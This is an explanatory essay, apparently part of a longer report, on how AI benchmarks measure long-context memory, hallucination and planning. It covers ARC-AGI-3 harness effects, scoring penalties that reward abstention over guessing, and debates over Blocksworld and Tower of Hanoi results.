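GraphWalks requires a model to combine information from different parts of a long prompt. The prompt lists links between labelled points, and the model might have to find every point reachable from a given start in a certain number of steps. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives scores of 99.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 98.7% for Astra, 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 90.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

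Some tests use real documents, which are messier than lists of links. LOONG, one of the tests in *You don't need long context*, has 1,600 questions that typically depend on several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. Another, from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions on sets of documents that average about 100,000 tokens. *CorpusQA* (2026) has questions about whole collections of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% on it with 128,000 tokens and 50.7% with a million, which was still by far the highest score of the three models tested at that length. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may well have closed much of the gap, since Astra does much better than Sol on MRCR. However, success with MRCR's planted items doesn't guarantee this.

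All these tests supply the whole text in one session, so a model could score 100% on every one and still retain nothing the next day.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues call long context and search "capability contortions", meaning that developers use a system's strengths to work around its weaknesses, which can hide how serious the weaknesses are. Developers use a long context in place of memory storage, and a search tool in place of both reliable recall and a store of the system's own experience. They therefore test narrow abilities separately instead of relying only on general tasks that a system might solve with such strategies.

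The case that a long context doesn't make up for missing long-term memory is strongest for long jobs. An assistant with a million-token window may seem to remember well for its first 50 days, then start to forget why its users made certain decisions. A week-long test would not reveal the problem. Notes don't fully solve it, because they contain only what the model selected, and some knowledge is hard to write down. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to write down how she knows.

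The reply is that people use notes too. An accountant who remembers none of her records but keeps them in a well-organised filing cabinet is still a good accountant. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger claim. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, another visitor, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what it says.

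Those conditions help decide when a model's notes should count as part of its memory. A file that the harness always supplies, and that the model reads and acts on, meets them fairly well, but an archive that the model often fails to search does not. Even if Otto's notebook is part of his memory, he may be worse than Inga at retaining anything he can't write in it. Tests that allow notes measure something different from tests that forbid them, and an ability profile can list both results.

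### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 can be used to test both positions, because the same model took it with different amounts of help keeping track of its work. It is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games to set a human baseline, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. People can solve every game, but a typical person does not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

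The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but discards the private reasoning the model writes before each move. According to OpenAI's July article, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own context management. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

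| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the second harness adds 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize also found it cheaper at every setting, costing $17,332 instead of $26,098 at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

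That row also suggests that preserved reasoning is not the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet its score rose by more than 61 points. Better handling of the game's history may account for much of the gain. Oddly, Astra did worse on the Standard harness with low effort than with none. Perhaps at low effort it reasoned in text that the harness then deleted, while with none it put more into its visible notes. But ARC Prize uses single runs, so some of these differences could be chance.

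Astra had the same weights on both harnesses, so the gap comes from how much information from earlier in the game reached the model, and in what form. The 62.7% therefore understates how well Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The adapter is arguably also closer to the conditions people had. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next. A person who had to work out the game again every turn from a list of past moves and a few notes would probably do much worse too.

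ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms, and because the organisation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Equal terms matter because many people compared Astra's 99.9%, scored on a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

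The two settings don't guarantee a high score either. In OpenAI's own test on the public games, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. The public games are harder than the ones behind Astra's 99.9%, but the gap between the scores is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The quality of each model's reasoning may also matter, since keeping a record of the reasoning helps most when the reasoning is good.

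A harness can also contain knowledge of the test. According to the technology blog Noqta, ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using a harness built around particular games. Chollet would accept general settings that any customer can switch on, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. Retained reasoning and compaction are settings of the first kind, so a gain from them is fairer evidence about Astra than a gain from game-specific help.

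Neither score measures long-term memory storage. The adapter carries information from one move to the next within a game, and ARC Prize did not test whether Astra could return to the game in a fresh session and play it better. The result supports judging models with their usual context management when a task fits in one session, but it does not answer the objection about jobs that last for months.

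### A man without new memories

In 1953 a surgeon operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old American with severe epilepsy, and removed parts of his brain, including most of the hippocampus on both sides. Molaison's seizures became less frequent, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. His measured IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 about two years after it. On a memory scale with an average of 100, he scored 67.

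Molaison could still hold information in mind while he attended to it. He once remembered the number 584 for 15 minutes by inventing an arithmetic scheme, but he forgot both the number and the scheme soon after his attention shifted, much as a language model can use the information in its context window but loses it when the session ends.

A person can lose the ability to store new long-term memories without losing general intelligence. Molaison lost that ability in 1953, but he could still reason, hold a conversation and solve crosswords, and few people would deny that he was intelligent. Similarly, a man known as N.A., injured by a fencing foil in 1960, had severe trouble forming new verbal memories but kept most of his other mental abilities.

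Molaison's normal IQ shows that his reasoning survived, but not that lasting memory is unimportant. An IQ test takes a few hours and provides most of the necessary information, so it barely depends on lasting memory. A long-context test has the same limitation. Despite his normal score, Molaison needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

Molaison also built his abilities during the 27 years when his memory worked. Without those years, he would have had little language or knowledge to reason with. A language model similarly acquires its abilities in training, before its weights are fixed. His case suggests that a mind must be able to store new memories to acquire a broad range of abilities, but can keep using those abilities after it loses that capacity.

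How much a lack of long-term memory counts against general intelligence depends on how the term is defined. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Molaison after his operation would fall short of 100, perhaps by about ten points, and so would a model that was perfect except for long-term memory storage. That is reasonable for a standard based on a healthy, well-educated adult, but it is a poor reason to say that either has no general intelligence. The lack matters more under the economic definition, because most jobs depend on remembering what happened last week.

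Notes would help a model more than they could have helped Molaison. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish a 750,000-word diary, and someone with his condition would have forgotten the beginning long before the end. A model can read the whole diary before answering a question, so its speed and long context make up for part of its missing long-term memory.

But Molaison could build a lasting skill through practice, which a model with fixed weights can't do. He practised tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before. A model with good notes has a record of practising but no lasting change in skill.

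### Learning during use

Continual learning means learning from new experience without losing what was learned earlier. Many of the systems that developers described in 2026 do this outside their weights. In September, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature for its coding tool Codex that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills. Astra can also search its earlier windows, so it may recover a test result that its notes left out. This addresses one weakness of compaction, which can drop the reason an attempted fix failed.

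Better software can help an agent get much more from its experience. In *Continual Harness*, Karten compares two agents that update their skills as they play the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The Continual Harness agent scored 20.54% and cost $774, while Hermes scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. Both used the same model and interface to the games, so the difference came from the rest of the software. Karten attributes the higher score mainly to needing fewer actions.

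Companies that sell or develop agent software report much larger gains, which need independent checks. Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. Agno reports that a small Gemini model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it had notes written by a stronger model, while its output fell from 195,000 to 65,000 tokens per game.

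Agno's result shows an advantage of written memory over human memory. Once one model has written down how something works, thousands of others can use the notes at once, whereas nobody can copy an experienced colleague's memory. But if the notes explain the same games that the small model then plays, the model is like a player using a walkthrough. The 96.42 would then show that the notes are good rather than that the small model has become better at learning games.

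A repeat test could separate these possibilities. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory by how much less work he needed to learn something a second time:

savings = (first effort − second effort) / first effort

Suppose a model needs 200 actions to finish a new game on Monday and 120 in a fresh session on Tuesday, using the notes it wrote on Monday, a saving of 40%. Without notes, a model with fixed weights should save nothing on average in the fresh session, however large its context window. If Monday's notes also reduced the number of actions it needed in a different game with related rules, it would have stored something more general than a walkthrough. People could take the same test, with and without notebooks, and return after a day, a month and a year.

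## How much should hallucination count against a model?

Hendrycks and colleagues give 4 points out of 100 for avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis runs a much stricter legal test, which gives no credit to work that contains one material hallucination, even if the work meets every requirement. Either weight can be reasonable, depending on how much harm an error would do. What we can infer about a model's intelligence from a hallucination is a separate question, and it depends on why the model stated the falsehood.

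### Why models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A language model first learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out Kalai's birthday from a million other people's. If his birthday is missing from the training data, every date is about equally plausible, so a guess will probably be wrong.

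Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. When half the statements to be sorted are true, a model fresh from this first stage of training obeys, roughly,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

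A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will misclassify about half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong. The exact formula subtracts two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training data well.

The paper also estimates how common such errors should be. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's method for working out how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, many facts that appear only once suggest that many others don't appear at all. Einstein's birthday appears often, and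 large models seldom get it wrong.

A model can also make errors because it repeats a mistake from its training data or is bad at a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Counting letters is hard partly because models process text in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

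### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers could use later stages of training to teach a model to admit ignorance. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimise for such tests end up training their models to guess.

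IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but was wrong 75% of the time. By OpenAI's figures, o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and almost never abstained. The GPT-5 model was right on 22% and abstained on 52%, and its 26% error rate was about a third of o4-mini's.

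Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and telling the model in advance how many:

- right answer: 1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

Here t is the confidence required. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a required confidence of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

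Suppose model A is right on 60% of questions, wrong on 10% and abstains on 30%, while model B is right on 65% and wrong on 35%.

| | Accuracy | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Model B | 65 | 30 | −40 |

B is more accurate, but A scores higher at any penalty above 0.2 per wrong answer. If B is a copy of A that guesses wherever A abstains, only 5 of its 30 guesses were right, so guessing raises its score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a fifth of the credit for a right one.

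How much an error should count therefore depends on the harm it does. Someone who asks for possible company names loses little from a bad suggestion, but a nurse who looks up a dose could harm a patient. If a wrong dose does at least nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. No single penalty suits both people. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds in a test will be somewhat arbitrary, which is why they want examiners to state them. Otherwise the test partly measures whether a model's usual level of caution matches the examiner's.

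### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a penalty of 1. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent uses authoritative sources to write questions that only an expert should be able to answer. Models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

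One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so partially correct answers and abstentions add nothing. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it was right on 36% of the questions and both GPT-5 and Grok 4 were right on 39%.

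Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and drops earlier ones that had become too easy. Jackson and colleagues had published some of the questions nearly a year earlier, so developers could have trained on the answers. But the average difference between models' scores on the public and private questions is only 0.2 points. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a different leader on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

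Readers can use the published figures to calculate how often Fable and Carbon were wrong and how a higher penalty would change their scores.

| | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 |

Fable would rank above Carbon if an error cost less than about half of what a right answer gains.

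The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Fable's rate works out to about 69%, though it was wrong on only 22% of all questions. A low rate also doesn't mean that users can trust the answers. At the launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. Haiku was right on only 16% of the questions and wrong on about 22%. Leaving out partially correct answers, Haiku was right 42% of the time when it answered, compared with 44% for GPT-5.

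In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. Together, the two scores add about 1.9 points more to Carbon's total than to Fable's. If the whole 15% went to accuracy, the test would instead add 1.4 points more to Fable's total. That swing of about 3.3 points matters because the index's leaders are only a point apart.

### Long answers and web search

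Many people use models with web search and ask for more than a number. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test from researchers in Switzerland and Germany. The test has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more from a second model.

| Hallucination rate | Without search | With search |
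|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both models date from late 2025. Newer ones may well do better, as they do on AA-Omniscience.

Search helped most with invented references. On the research questions, it cut Opus's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%. Opus also cited real sources that didn't support its claims, and search reduced these errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. These errors are harder to catch because the reader has to open the source to find them.

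Longer reasoning didn't always help, since it led to longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. If each claim in a report has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a report with 50 claims has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. To raise that to 90%, each claim would need a 99.8% chance of being right. A human author would need the same accuracy, so a fair comparison has to use human reports of similar length.

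### Ignorance, poor self-knowledge or habit?

When a model gives a wrong answer, it either lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, but neither explains why it answered at all. The model may have been unable to tell that it was likely to be wrong, which would be a serious limitation in a general intelligence. Or it may have been able to tell and guessed anyway because of its training.

Researchers study hallucination through calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, it is right 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward preferred answers, and less so afterwards. OpenAI reported that the average gap between probability and accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

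GPT-4 therefore had good information about its likely errors, and later training obscured some of it. This evidence comes from only one old model, and choosing between four options is easier than recognising that a date it has just given is a guess. Kalai and colleagues also cite research that found signs of uncertainty in models' internal activity, and other work that detects hallucinations from inconsistent answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different answers for Kalai's birthday, for example, showed that it was guessing.

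Progress on AA-Omniscience suggests that models can use such information. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, which means it answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. A year later, Carbon answered 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. The questions had changed by then, but easy ones had been removed, which should have led to more errors.

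Carbon must have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, because it kept most of its right answers. If Gemini 3 Pro had instead abstained at random until it was wrong on only 5% of the questions, it would have been right on only about 7%. Much of the earlier hallucination was therefore avoidable without a large gain in knowledge. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better detection of likely errors and how much from a weaker tendency to guess.

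Kalai and colleagues suggest asking the same questions with different stated penalties for errors, which could help distinguish two failures. A model that guesses just as often when the penalty is nine points as when it is one isn't responding to the penalty. A model that abstains more under the higher penalty, but withholds right and wrong answers in equal proportion, is responding to the penalty but can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

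A high general score is a poor guide to how well a model avoids hallucination. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B did well on their hallucination test, although newer models beat it on most other tests. MiniMax M2 did poorly on their test despite doing well on the Intelligence Index of the time.

### How people compare

People also state falsehoods with confidence. In 1995 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired". People recalled a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep", 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in the other. The same year, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and about a quarter came to remember at least part of it.

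People overestimate their knowledge too. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value fell outside the range about 40% of the time, when it should have done so only 2% of the time. Weather forecasters do much better when they give the chance of rain, probably because they soon find out whether they were right.

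People form false memories, so a tendency to state falsehoods doesn't rule out general intelligence. The error rates from memory experiments aren't comparable with those for models, though, because psychologists designed the experiments to produce errors. The errors also differ in kind, since false memories tend to fit something a person really saw or could have lived through. Few people would invent a stranger's birthday, as a model might, after being told to answer only if they knew it.

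A person with no specialist knowledge could take AA-Omniscience, admit ignorance on nearly every question and score about 0. That would have beaten GPT-5 when the benchmark launched, since GPT-5's figures imply a score of about −10. Yet GPT-5 knew the answers to 39% of the questions, which were written for experts in 42 topics. This ranking makes sense for someone who will act on the answers without checking them, but it would be misleading as a ranking of knowledge. An ability profile should therefore list what a model knows separately from how well it recognises what it doesn't know.

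How much it matters whether a model can tell what it doesn't know depends on how we define general intelligence. If we define it as the ability to do people's jobs, this matters because even a 5% error rate can force an employer to check every answer when nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a wrong fact matters little in itself, but a system that can't tell what it doesn't know will struggle to decide what to learn next.

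### Can hallucination be eliminated?

Kalai and colleagues disagree with researchers who argue that language models will always hallucinate. They say hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from the first stage of training, and only if the models' probabilities fit the training text well. As a counterexample, they describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, though it can do very little.

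Some mathematical work also uses "hallucination" in an unusual sense. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, applies the word to any statement that could not have come from the source of the training data. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. A correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination. Proving that a model must hallucinate in this sense therefore doesn't by itself show that it must state falsehoods.

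Another argument starts from problems that are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a good code. Any model will be unable to solve some of these problems, but it can still answer "I don't know."

A calibrated model that abstains whenever it is less than 99% sure will still be wrong in one of every 100 answers it gives with 99% confidence. To avoid such errors, it would have to decline every question on which it had any doubt, including many it would have answered correctly. Even then, it would repeat any falsehood that its training data had made it certain of. A model that answers a wide range of questions will therefore make some errors, as any human expert does.

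In a long answer, a model can leave out a doubtful detail or mark it as uncertain without refusing the whole request. Suppose most of the errors in a 50-claim report are among its five least certain claims. If the model can identify those five, it can remove most of the errors by dropping them and still keep 90% of the claims.

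## What do planning errors show?

Hendrycks and colleagues give planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, only one point out of 100. Other researchers have given it far more weight, citing language models' failures on even simple planning problems as evidence that the models only match patterns. But a model may also produce a wrong plan because it makes a mistake while carrying out steps it knows, or because the test is flawed.

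### Stacking blocks

The standard test comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues. In its best-known part, Blocksworld, a solver rearranges blocks on a table, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. If block A starts on block B and the goal is to have B on A, one correct plan is to take A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and put it on A.

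Mystery Blocksworld restates Blocksworld problems in misleading words. For example, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting one down becomes "succumb". The rules still specify what each action does, so a solver that relied only on the rules would do equally well on both versions.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) tested language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It compared ordinary models with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

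| | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary language model | 62.6% | Below 5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt included instructions for translating the words back. o1-preview did much better, but its score fell to 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. It also solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps.

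People aren't perfect at Blocksworld either. In a 2023 study by the same group, 39 of 50 people (78%) produced a valid plan for one of the small problems. o1-preview scored above that human baseline when the problems used meaningful names.

### Do newer models need the names?

Changing the names in a planning problem doesn't change its structure, so a lower score shows that a model was relying on the meaning of the words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without a separate reasoning stage, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40.0% with every name replaced.

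People rely on meaning too, so doing so is not always a weakness. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps the names meaningful, on the grounds that disguising them would test symbol manipulation instead of planning in natural language. Models sometimes even do better with meaningless symbols, as Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* when they asked models to write programs that solve a whole class of problems.

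The best newer models do almost as well when the names are removed. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, later updated), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
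|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning software) | 234 | 234 |

Recognising the disguised puzzles and recalling how to solve them doesn't seem to explain Gemini's result. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But with random names, it solved 7 fewer tasks in the domains it recognised, down from 104, and 7 fewer in those it never recognised, down from 141.

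Gemini's planning is still uneven. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, where a standard planning program solved 34. The planning program also ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit, while the models needed far more computing power. A language model is therefore an inefficient way to get a plan for most of these tasks, but this inefficiency has little bearing on whether it can plan.

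PlanBench has become easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, on its own, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets, including two with disguised names. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the paper's planning system, so progress varies across companies.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking* started a public dispute about whether reasoning models can reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves,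 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, even though following an algorithm should be easier than finding one.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the test for most of this and made three main objections.

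- Long solutions may not fit within a model's output limit, and models sometimes cut their answers short.
- Some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs.
- When asked for a program that prints the solution, models did very well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

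The output limit can't explain the failures at eight disks. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves needed take about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early by choice. But Shojaee and colleagues point out in a revised version of their paper that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, which stopping early can't explain.

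Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues now consider only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They note that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. They also reply that standard code for these puzzles probably appears in the training data, but the programs still suggest that the models knew the method they failed to carry out move by move.

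Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) re-ran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working in dialogue struggled from four disks onwards. The copies seldom made illegal moves but often went back and forth without making progress.

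In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, since a long plan may repeat one simple pattern and a short one may require the solver to see that reaching one goal blocks another.

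None of these experiments included people. Many adults would probably make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, at least without disks to look at. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that this doesn't excuse the models' mistakes, because he wants AGI to combine the strengths of people and machines. That goal is reasonable, but it sets a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult.

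The models in this dispute are also old. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift-scheduling problem, longer than the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. This shows that a model can write more than a thousand correct steps without tools, though one success doesn't show how often GPT-5 could do it.

### A skill learned by imitation

A model can solve a hard problem and fail an easier one of the same kind. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a clear example with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch using only a million solutions to the puzzle. Each solution began with a randomly scrambled board, followed by the moves a solving program made.

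The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. Yet it failed on a board one move from completion. Given an already solved board, it made several moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained no example that started from such an easy board. Every training solution passed through a board one move from completion, so the model was trained on the last move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. It had learned to continue a certain kind of solution, which is only part of the ability to solve the puzzle.

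Bhatia's model is much simpler than a commercial one. It had no language to reason in, no way to check a draft, and no training that rewarded finishing a puzzle. The experiment shows that imitation can produce a partial skill that looks complete on ordinary tests, but it doesn't show that larger models fail for the same reason. Shojaee and colleagues do suggest a similar explanation for failures on River Crossing, which is that larger versions of the puzzle may be rare on the web.

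### How small errors add up

Errors build up over the steps of a plan just as they do over the claims in a long report. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and a single error ruins the plan, a model that corrects nothing has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it catches and corrects some of its errors, the chance becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

where e is the error rate per step, c is the share of errors that it corrects, and n is the number of steps.

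| Error rate per step | Errors corrected | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | None | 90% | 37% |

Correcting nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many, but in practice, improving correction may be easier than preventing errors. A programmer who makes a mistake every few minutes can still finish a large project because tests and error messages reveal most of the mistakes, and an agent with the same tests has the same advantage.

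Correction works only if the model can tell right steps from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong. If it fixes nine in ten of those errors but also wrongly changes 1% of its correct steps, its error rate rises to about 1.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they altered some Blocksworld problems so that no plan could succeed. When the terms in the problems were replaced with random names, o1-preview recognised 16% of the impossible problems but also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

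Some errors can't be corrected even when the model detects them. An agent that notices it has sent a payment to the wrong account may not get the money back. When an action can't be undone, the model's initial error rate matters more than its ability to recover.

The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely at every step, which doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results. At a constant error rate, a model that typically makes its first error around move 40 should complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so it must have made more errors per move as the number of disks grew. Random variation in the output alone doesn't explain the errors either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with randomness turned on and none with it turned off.

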